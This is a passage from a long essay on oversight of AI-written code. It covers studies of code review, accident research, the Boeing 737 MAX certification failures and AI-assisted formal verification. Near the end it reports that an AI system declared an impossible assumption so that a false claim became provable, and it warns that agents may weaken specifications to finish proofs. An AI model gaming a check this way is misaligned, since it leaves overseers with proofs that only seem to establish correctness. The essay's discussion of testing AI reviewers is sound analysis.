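But the agents may have improved, since all of the main ones were updated in 2025. Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code. They argue that reviewers who had good reason to trust the code more would still have inspected it as closely, and that the drop in comments suggests they did not. This argument is weaker than it sounds because comments record the problems a reviewer raises, not how carefully the reviewer reads. A reviewer who reads every line of a faultless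 change may have nothing to write. Approvals also need fewer comments than requests for changes, so a rise in approvals would bring somewhat fewer comments even if everyone read as closely as before.

The time reviewers took does not settle the matter either. The median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but that includes time spent in a queue. Yu and colleagues also attribute the shift to reviewers' experience rather than the passing months, but the two are hard to separate because each person's later reviews happened later in the year.

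*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, found less cause for concern. It measured variety of vocabulary, information content, references to specific code and requests for action in 10,104 comments. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but none of the four measures declined as they gained experience, and the average length of a comment barely changed.

Some code changes need little discussion. *Pomona* (2026) describes an agent that makes small improvements to code at Bloomberg, the financial data company. One team accepted 32 of the agent's 39 pull requests, and 25 of those 32 drew no comment beyond the required human review. The team chose how many changes to request, and many were easy to judge, so the lack of comments is weak evidence that reviewers were inattentive.

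More recent data suggests that workload may explain why reviewers comment less on each line. Bodkin and colleagues studied pull requests from 224 organisations with public AI projects, comparing early 2024 with the period up to June 2026. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier level for changes with visible signs of AI use, and to 46% for changes without them. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on that larger amount of code, the rate would have fallen to about 35% of the earlier level. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as before, with about a third as much attention for each line.

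Many changes get no visible human attention. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61.38% of 33,596 pull requests by agents, and visible human participation in only 15.9%. More than a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent. People may have read some changes without leaving a trace in the public record.

In companies, people still appear to review most AI-written code, but often without understanding all of it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. In it, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. Yet 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident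 that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if human review looks overstretched. The survey also collected people's impressions and did not test what they understood. Still, some answers suggest that reviewers lack context, which is a separate problem from flagging attention. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change will affect the rest of the system, and 68% said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer study. Being more alert would not help a reviewer who has never learned how the bank handles repeated charges.

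The remedy depends on the cause. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals, which may reduce habituation. If reviewers lack context, the code's authors need to explain their changes better. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and found that they were willing to review AI-written changes if a person had limited the scope of the changes, explained and tested them, and would maintain them after merging. Otherwise, the reviewer has to do the author's work before starting the review. If there is too much code to review, the company has to write less of it, hire more reviewers or accept that some of it will go unread.

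### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

An obvious response to repeated failures is to have more experienced people review AI-assisted changes. According to press reports, Amazon did this in March 2026 after four serious incidents on its shopping website in one week, requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for such changes. In one of the incidents, customers could not check out or see their account details or product prices for six hours.

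Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it requires no such sign-off, and its own statement calls the reports of new approval requirements false. The statement adds that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents that complicate this account. The Financial Times saw an early version of a meeting document that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and a later version that omitted this. CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

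Amazon evidently planned closer checks on some changes, but a company-wide rule on senior approval remains unconfirmed. In the incident that Amazon does connect with AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. That could be automation bias, although Amazon has not said whether the engineer had any reason to doubt the advice. A check that applied only to AI-written code would have missed the error. A senior engineer might have recognised the old instructions as wrong if she had worked on that system recently and had time to read the change.

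### Partial understanding and none

People who accept code without reading it often argue that nobody ever fully understood a large system, and the Claude Code team says the same about its own product. This lack of full understanding is not necessarily a problem as long as someone understands each part, but a company may find it hard to tell whether anyone does.

Suppose the shop has ten engineers and its software has 40 parts, of which each engineer understands eight. If their knowledge is spread evenly, two people understand each part. If all ten understand the same eight, nobody understands the other 32. Every engineer understands a fifth of the system in both cases, so a manager who asked each of them how much they knew would hear the same answers, and wouldn't discover the gap in the second case until one of the 32 parts failed.

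Bodkin and colleagues propose a standard that fits this distinction. For every important aspect of a piece of work, at least one of the people responsible should be able to explain it, but no one has to explain everything. They make an exception for the inner workings of AI models, which nobody in the industry understands well. A team of ordinary size could meet this standard, and many good teams probably met it before agents existed, without writing it down.

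Code review helped developers learn from one another. Greiler cites Caulo and colleagues' study of 32,062 pull requests, which found signs of developers learning from earlier reviews. When one developer and an agent do all the checking, the developer may learn a good deal, but nobody else does. The company then has only one person who understands the payment code, and it loses that understanding when she leaves.

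The objection applies more strongly to the many companies that already ran old software whose authors had left long ago. They kept it running, sometimes for decades, mainly by changing it as little as possible. With agents, a company can merge new code that nobody there understands and keep changing it every day.

One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees instead compared AI to compilers. People distrusted compilers at first and felt they had to check the machine code, but most eventually stopped writing machine code. The interviewee expected the same to happen with AI. But programmers who gave up machine code still wrote and understood the source code, and a compiler has to preserve the meaning of that code. An agent has to make decisions that the request leaves open. For example, "Retry the charge after ten seconds" does not specify whether the second attempt should keep the ID of the first.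 A specification that covered every such detail would make the comparison much better, but somebody would have to understand payments well enough to write it.

The head of payments can explain the double charges to the directors as long as at least one engineer knows the retry code or can learn it within a day or two. If nobody can, an agent may still give her a clear explanation, but no one at the shop will be able to tell her whether it is true.

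## What accident research says about delegating safety checks

Bainbridge and the automation-bias researchers studied people who watch machines. Other researchers have asked how whole organisations fail, mostly by studying accidents in nuclear power, space flight and shipping. Each of their four best-known accounts leads to a prediction about automated code review, and a company could test most of them against its own records.

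### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His *Accidents, Normal* counts four failures at the plant. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and over half of the radioactive core melted. The rest might have melted too, but someone who arrived two hours into the accident saw what was wrong.

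Perrow calls this a normal accident because it follows from the system's design, however rarely it happens. It requires complex interactions, meaning that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot quickly understand. It also requires tight coupling, meaning that one failure leads to the next with little time or slack for anyone to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand a failure even if they cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a colleague can teach an absent lecturer's class. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

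An accident can happen even when every part works correctly. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded during the descent, which engineers expected of such legs. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air.

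Code review mostly examines one change at a time. A company that merges 2,500 changes in a day has about 3 million pairs of changes that could interact. At 30,000 changes it has about 450 million, so 12 times the output creates 144 times as many pairs. Nearly all of these pairs are unrelated, and the tests in a merge queue catch some of the problems in the rest. But if Perrow is right, as reviewers get better, a growing share of the serious incidents that remain will not be explained by any single faulty change. For example, one agent might write a retry that correctly reuses the ID of the first charge, while another saves memory by making the payment system delete IDs after five seconds. Each change looks fine alone, but a retry after those five seconds would charge the customer twice.

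### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that did dangerous work and rarely had accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes American aircraft carriers. It begins with the prevailing view that most organisations of this kind "will fail spectacularly at some point".

Aircraft carriers are so complex that no one, on or off the ship, can know every task that keeps the planes flying safely. But the crew divides the work among groups that know their own tasks thoroughly, and several people check the most dangerous steps. At least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing plane. Rochlin and colleagues expected a rigid military hierarchy and were surprised by how flexibly the crew worked from day to day, with even the lowest-ranking sailor able to abort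 a landing.

The psychologist Karl Weick and others later summarised what such organisations have in common. The Academy of Management lists five principles: sensitivity to operations, preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, resilience and deference to expertise. Preoccupation with failure means treating a near miss as a sign that something is wrong, even though the safeguards worked. Deference to expertise means that in a crisis the person who knows most about the problem decides, whatever their rank.

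On this account, two companies with identical AI reviewers could have very different safety records. The safer one would investigate small anomalies and let an engineer who knows the code stop a release. AI could help with the anomalies, since an agent can read every line of a log, which a person would find tedious. Deferring to experts is harder for a company that has stopped reading its code, because it may have none left.

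### Who is right about dangerous organisations

The two schools have argued for decades. Perrow's side points out that trying harder doesn't remove interactions nobody can foresee. Sagan, whose work on redundant guards supports the same view, compared the two theories using near misses in the American nuclear arsenal and found the high-reliability account inadequate. Training had often been ineffective, and the organisations had often failed to learn from accidents because learning conflicted with their interests. High-reliability researchers can cite the safety records of real organisations and ask why some have so few accidents if accidents are inevitable.

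Examples alone can't settle this debate. Leveson and colleagues observe that a plane crash seems to support Perrow, while a falling crash rate seems to support his opponents. They find serious faults in both theories. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons among the systems most prone to normal accidents, yet commercial flying is very safe and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. He also admitted that he might have judged an industry's complexity and coupling partly by its accident rate, which would make his theory circular.

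The high-reliability researchers chose organisations for their good records, so their studies can't show that the five principles produced those records. The carriers also benefited from technology that changed slowly, crews with nearly complete technical knowledge of their work, and captains who could cancel flights in bad weather during peacetime. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, adds that the units originally studied did not necessarily represent their whole organisations.

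A software company that changes its product thousands of times a day and competes on speed has none of these advantages. It would still benefit from investigating near misses and listening to experts, but the carriers' record is poor evidence that this would be enough. Perrow's theory is a better guide to which failures will get past a reviewer, though it is little help in predicting how often they will happen.

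### What fast rollback can and cannot loosen

Leveson and colleagues point out that engineers can choose how tightly to couple a system, which both sides tend to overlook. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers kept aircraft far apart, giving controllers time to correct mistakes. Similarly, if a software company can revert any change within a minute, a fault has less time to spread, so the company can take the risk of merging more changes with less checking.

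A sailor can safely be given the power to abort a carrier landing because the sailor can only send the aircraft round again, which is nearly always safe over an empty sea, and doesn't need to know what the rest of the ship is doing. At a busy airport, a pilot who goes round again may come too close to another aircraft taking off. Software changes differ in the same way. Reverting a change to a help page is nearly always safe, but reverting one that has already converted customers' records to a new format is riskier, because the old code may not be able to read the new records.

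A company could therefore give an AI agent authority like the sailor's. The agent could revert changes in parts of the software where reverting is always safe, but it couldn't merge anything. Both theories support this arrangement because it loosens the coupling and lets whoever notices a problem stop it.

Rollback does nothing for harm that has already happened. If a fault harms people at a steady rate, the total is

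number harmed = rate × (time to notice + time to revert)

If the online shop double-charges 40 customers a minute, takes 20 minutes to notice and needs five more to revert the change, it double-charges 1,000 customers. Cutting the time to revert from five minutes to one only reduces that to 840. The shop can refund these customers, but nobody can make medical records private again after a fault has published them. For faults like that, a company has to rely on checks before the release, however quickly it can revert.

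### The normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped from one of the booster rockets through a joint that two rubber rings, called O-rings, should have sealed. Engineers had first found damage to an O-ring after a flight in 1981.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's records of the Challenger disaster for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), and they convinced her that managers had mostly followed the safety rules. She had expected to find, as many people had concluded, that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule. When damage appeared, engineers analysed it, found reasons to think it tolerable and formally recorded it as an acceptable risk. The shuttle then flew, and its safe return became evidence that the risk was acceptable. Vaughan called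 this process the normalisation of deviance. The night before Challenger's final launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete, and the company's managers withdrew the advice.

The backup O-ring made the decision easier. According to Leveson and colleagues, NASA relied on it to hold if the first ring failed, but the first ring's failure caused the backup to fail too. Perrow doesn't count Challenger as a normal accident, because he thinks people made large, avoidable mistakes. Vaughan would agree that the outcome was avoidable, but her account makes it hard to find the point at which a reasonable engineer would have seen the mistake.

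Automated review creates many opportunities for this process. An AI reviewer might warn that a gift-card feature creates a new ID for each payment attempt. The team dismisses the warning because the bank has always replied on time and the amounts are small, both of which are true. Nothing goes wrong, so the team sets the reviewer to stop reporting the pattern. A year later, the same code handles all of the shop's payments. Vaughan's account predicts that some serious incidents will involve a risk that the company had already been warned about, discussed and formally accepted. A company could check for this after each incident by searching the warnings it had dismissed.

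Relaxing a check is not always normalisation of deviance. The Claude Code team may have been right to stop requiring human review of certain files, depending on whether its evidence could have shown that those files still needed review. Three months without an incident is weak evidence, because a dangerous file can easily go that long without causing one. Planting faults to see whether the reviewer catches them gives much better evidence, because the reviewer could fail the test.

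### Drift under cost pressure

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained how work can become less safe without anyone seeing a warning or deciding to take more risk. He described work as taking place within three boundaries. Beyond one the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond another the staff have more work than they can bear, and beyond the third the work is unsafe. Managers push to save money and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, and both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary. Several layers of protection can make this movement harder to notice, because skipping one check has no visible effect while the others hold.

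Rasmussen analysed the capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open. The accident killed 193 people. In Leveson and colleagues' summary of his analysis, different people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each person's decisions could be sensible within their own area, but none of them could see how the decisions would combine.

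A company that uses AI review will probably face both of Rasmussen's pressures, because human review costs money and many engineers find it tedious. If people review 20% of changes and the company cuts that share by a tenth every quarter because nothing has gone wrong, they will review less than 6% after three years, though no manager will have approved a cut that large. In Rasmussen's model, the share keeps falling until an incident forces it up, and then starts falling again. Amazon's promise of "controlled friction" after its outages in March 2026 looks like such a correction. A company can at least see the drift by comparing its current level of review with the level several years ago, not just last quarter's.

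### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

The Boeing 737 MAX case involved most of these problems and an unusually well-documented system of delegated checks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, must approve every new aircraft design before an airline can fly it. The FAA has never had enough staff to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has delegated some of the work to people in the industry. Regulators in other countries do this too.

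Under the system in force since 2009, a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees who decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design meet the rules. At the time of the MAX, Boeing called these employees authorised representatives. The FAA was supposed to delegate low-risk and well-understood work and do anything new or critical to safety itself.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is one of the fullest accounts of what happened. Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. Its tone is often angry, but its main factual claims come from Boeing and FAA documents and from interviews with people involved. In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated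 79 of 91, or 87%.

In the same month, Boeing surveyed its representatives. Of those who answered, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Congress learned of the survey from a whistleblower.

### How MCAS changed, and who knew

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and the position of the engines changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle at which its wings met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

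The first version worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could repeatedly move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. Boeing did not then redo its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic" | At least four authorised representatives eventually knew, but the committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA |
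| June 2013 | Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, to avoid extra costs, certification work and pilot training | A representative agreed to the plan |
| December 2015 | A representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS | Boeing colleagues |
| March 2016 | Hours after managers approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign |
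| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation | Boeing colleagues, who discounted the concerns |

Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a problem within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to report the simulator result, and the committee says that the representatives did not always break the rules when they stayed silent. They were not required to tell the FAA everything it would have wanted to know.

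The approval of the redesign shows how little a named decision-maker may know. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved it he did not know that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He had relied on engineers he did not formally supervise, and said that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me." The DRIs that Dorsey and Botha propose for Block would also answer for work by people from many teams, and could easily end up like Teal, with control over a decision but without the knowledge to make it well.

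### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a new MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air took off with a faulty replacement sensor, and MCAS began to push the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the spare cockpit seat, recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. They did, and landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings from the flight in the maintenance log, but not that the crew had used the switches.

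A high-reliability organisation would have treated the previous day's flight as an emergency. Instead, another crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning without knowing what had saved the last one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The crew had no working alert to tell them that the two sensors disagreed. Boeing had known since August 2017 that this alert did not work on most MAX aircraft, but it planned to wait until 2020 to repair it, and an authorised representative had accepted the delay.

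After the first crash, the FAA let the MAX keep flying and reminded pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

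The Ethiopian crew did use the switches to cut the power, according to Ethiopia's accident investigators. But MCAS had already moved the stabiliser, and the pilots could not move it back by hand at the speed they were flying. They appear to have restored the power, and MCAS then activated again. Cutting the power was like a rollback that stops faulty code but leaves the damaged data in place. Grounding the fleet after the first crash would have been a more effective rollback. The FAA had the authority to do that during the more than four months between the crashes, but its officials decided the risk was acceptable for the time being.

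### What happened to the people, the company and the regulator

Boeing's board dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, and he left with about $62 million in pay and pension benefits. In 2022, he paid $1 million to settle a claim by the financial regulator that he had misled investors about the MAX's safety, without admitting or denying it. Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, was the only person to face a criminal trial. He had asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual, and prosecutors accused him of deceiving the agency. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

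The case against the company lasted longer. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a federal appeals ruling, sets out its history. In January 2021, the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing accepted responsibility, and the department agreed to postpone prosecution if the company met certain conditions. In May 2024, four months after a panel blew off another MAX in flight, the department said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. But a year later, the department agreed not to prosecute.

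Under the new agreement, Boeing would pay or invest $1.1 billion, covering fines, compensation for the families, and safety and quality measures. Although Boeing was in trouble over delegated checks, it was again allowed to select its own checker. Fortune (2025) reports that it could choose its compliance consultant and would have no independent monitor.

Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case against Boeing on 6 November 2025 because he believed the law gave him little choice, though FlightGlobal quotes his view that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court* reports that prosecutors favoured the deal because they feared a jury might acquit Boeing and it would escape further punishment. Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 families actively supported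 the deal.

Other families appealed. On 31 March 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Justice Department had not violated their rights as crime victims, and that the court had no power to review whether dropping the case served the public. In May, the court declined to rehear the appeals, as Curley (2026) reports in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*. The department can still revive the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

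The families received money more reliably than they received an explanation in court. *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a $444.5 million fund for the estates of the 346 victims was about to start paying in September 2026, an average of about $1.3 million per victim. In a separate civil case, an Illinois jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

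The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. The new MCAS compares readings from both sensors and activates only once for each event, and pilots must train in a simulator. In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each company representative individually, manufacturers must disclose much more about systems that can act without the pilot's command, and managers face penalties for interfering with representatives' work. The FAA had taken back the final inspection of each new MAX in 2019, and in September 2025 it began alternating weeks with Boeing. In 2024, an expert panel required by Congress reported that Boeing's reforms had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against representatives but not eliminated them.

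### Delegation, money and concealment

The share of certification work the FAA delegated cannot fully explain the Boeing MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. Government auditors found that in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, a larger share than Boeing approved for the MAX. Perrow warns that investigators often blame whatever conditions they find after an accident, without checking for places that had the same conditions but no accident. American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, but many of their aircraft were designed when the FAA delegated less, so this record doesn't vindicate the later system.

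Boeing would have faced commercial pressure under any system of approval. It was trying to catch up with a new Airbus model, and the managers of the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing almost $400 million. This gave Boeing a strong reason to describe MCAS as a small addition to an existing system. Penalties did little to offset that incentive. In 2015, Boeing settled a series of earlier safety cases with an initial payment of $12 million, which was less than seven hours' gross profit at its average rate over the period when most of the violations occurred.

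A regulator that delegates nothing can still make a wrong decision if a company hides information from it. The FAA's own officials, not Boeing's representatives, agreed to remove MCAS from the manual, and they decided wrongly because they had not heard about the redesign. More independence would not have helped them without that information. The FAA also made some poor decisions with the information it had. Its managers overruled the agency's technical experts on the MAX's rudder cables, and the agency let Boeing leave out a modern crew-alerting system partly because of the cost.

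Delegation did make the other two problems worse. Several Boeing employees whose job was to represent the FAA knew about the slow response in the simulator or the risk from a single sensor. They discussed their concerns with Boeing colleagues but had no clear duty to tell the FAA. Requiring them to report would have been a modest change, and it might have given the FAA the facts it needed in time. If the FAA had only taken back more of the tasks, its staff would still have depended on what Boeing chose to show them.

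A software company that uses AI review has a similar conflict of interest. The company chooses the reviewer, writes its instructions, decides what it can see, and earns money when changes pass. The reviewer's skill matters less if the company doesn't show it the decisive test result.

### Where the comparison with AI reviewers breaks down

Boeing's representatives had careers to protect, which gave them a reason to keep quiet that an AI reviewer doesn't have. Conscience sometimes led them to speak up anyway, and several raised the right concerns inside the company. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the MAX factory, warned his superiors four months before the first crash that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft, and he later testified to Congress. An AI reviewer usually has no way to take a concern outside the company, and most companies would not want it to have one.

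AI reviewers can be tested much more thoroughly than human ones. A human representative might face a decision like the MCAS redesign once in a career, so nobody could measure how well that person makes such decisions. A company can test an AI reviewer on 3,000 changes with known faults. If the reviewer finds every fault and the changes are a fair sample, the company can be 95% confident that the reviewer misses fewer than one in 1,000 faults of that kind.

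The company can also test whether the AI reviewer yields to undue pressure, whereas Boeing could measure such pressure only by asking people how they felt. The company could submit the same faulty change twice, once with a manager's note about the release already being late, and see whether the reviewer is more lenient when the note is included. Engineers could repeat this with hundreds of different notes and correct the reviewer if it becomes more lenient. A human inspector would notice such an experiment after a few repetitions.

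These tests still depend on someone having thought of the fault. Boeing's engineers considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, but they assumed that pilots would respond quickly, and the design would have passed a test built on the same assumption. An AI reviewer's mistakes can also spread further than one inspector's, because a company may use the same reviewer for every team. It is also easier to pressure. A manager who wants fewer objections can change one line in the reviewer's instructions, making it more lenient with everything it reviews from then on, instead of pressuring dozens of inspectors, some of whom might complain. If the company keeps a history of those instructions, investigators can at least see who changed the line and when.

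## What can stand in for a person who understands the system

At Boeing, somebody usually knew about the danger, but the knowledge did not reach the decision-makers. At a software company whose agents write and review its code, there may be nobody who knows about a danger in it. Hidden scenarios, staged releases and review by another company's model can all catch faults, but when a fault gets through, the head of payments still has nobody to explain the code to her.

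Companies and researchers are trying to replace the person who understands the system with mathematical proofs, explanations from an AI system, records of how agents did the work, and outside inspectors. Accountability for delegated work needs someone with control, someone who could have known, someone who can explain, and someone who can bear the consequences. Each substitute helps with only some of these requirements.

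### Proving that code meets a specification

A test shows what a program does with the inputs somebody tried. A formal proof can cover every possible input, but it needs a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must do, written in a logical language. The proof is a chain of steps from the program's definition to the specification. A separate program, the proof checker, accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules of logic.

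Take the bank in the story of the double charges. Suppose each payment request carries an ID and a price p, and the bank keeps a list of the IDs it has already charged. If a request's ID is not on the list, the bank takes p and adds the ID. If the ID is on the list, the bank takes nothing. One possible specification is:

*Specification A: for every payment ID, the bank takes at most p in total.*

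The proof is by induction on the number of requests. Before the first request, the bank has taken nothing, so A holds. Suppose A holds after n requests and another one arrives. If its ID is on the list, the bank takes nothing and every total stays the same. If its ID is not on the list, the bank has never taken money under that ID, so the ID's total rises from 0 to p. A still holds in both cases, so it holds after any sequence of requests, not just the thousand sequences that a thousand tests would have covered.

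Language models make mistakes in long arguments, and a proof about real software can have millions of steps. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that these mistakes hardly matter, because a proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, connects the new interest in proofs with the loss of understanding. People don't fully understand the programs that agents write, so they need another way to be sure that the programs work.

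### 123 libraries and 20 person-years

Formal proof used to be too expensive for nearly all software. A famous exception is seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced a much larger project. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running code on huge numbers of random and malformed inputs.

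The team automatically converted existing fuzz tests into specifications, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A fuzz test might, for example, feed random files to a library that reads documents and watch for crashes. The corresponding specification requires that no file of up to 64 MB causes a crash. Fuzzing could never establish this, because there are about 10²⁴ possible files of just ten bytes. OpenNET also reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

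EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantee covers only 239 specified ways into the libraries. From each of these, the compiled program must exit normally, without a crash, a failed internal check or a memory-safety error (a misuse of memory that attackers can often exploit). The proofs also assume a simplified model of Linux and of one type of processor, RISC-V. Most phones and servers use other processors, for which the compiled code is different.

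*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes a result that would take a person about 25 years of working days to read, at one line a second for eight hours a day. Nobody has to read it, because the checker verifies the proofs. That is an advantage for a company that can no longer read all its own code.

But the 123 libraries can't be compared directly with the 20 person-years spent on seL4, because most of the October proofs prove less. The seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires on every input, while most of the October proofs show only that a program does not crash or misuse memory. A currency library could meet such a specification and still get every conversion wrong. Claude came closer to seL4 in one part of the October project, where it proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a method of compressing data, follows the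 published standard. The project is still strong evidence that proofs take far less work with AI, but it is weaker evidence of how much less work a proof like seL4's would take.

### A correct proof of the wrong specification

The online shop's faulty code can charge a customer twice and still satisfy specification A. The shop first tries to charge the customer under one ID, and the bank takes p. The bank's reply gets lost, so the shop tries again under a new ID, and the bank takes p again. The customer has now paid 2p, but the proof is still correct because neither ID has a total above p.

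A better specification changes one word or so:

*Specification B: for every order, the bank takes at most p in total.*

An attempt to prove B for the shop's code fails in the case where the ID is not on the list, because the bank may already have taken the money for the same order under another ID. Claude or an engineer would find this fault before the release. If the shop instead uses one ID for each order, B follows directly from A.

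Somebody still has to think of B, which requires knowing that a retry might get a new ID, or at least that customers pay for orders and not for IDs. But that is much easier than reading all the payment code, which may be the best argument for formal proof in a company where few people understand the system. A manager can read B in a few seconds and ask a bank's engineer whether anything is missing.

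Even B holds only for the bank in the model. If the real bank deletes its list of IDs every night, a retry just after midnight can charge the customer twice, and the checker won't detect the error. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, distinguish two gaps, one between the model and the real system and the other between the specification and what people want. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty, but they cite some striking failures. When researchers asked Claude for a model of Etcd, a widely used database, it essentially reproduced the textbook version of the method Etcd is based on. That model passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions of systems scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real code.

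In another example from Tolmach and Klaus, researchers gave an AI system the false claim "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" to translate into formal language. (The right answer is 5 × 9 = 45.) The system declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent under pressure to finish a proof has an incentive to weaken the claim in this way instead of finding the bug.

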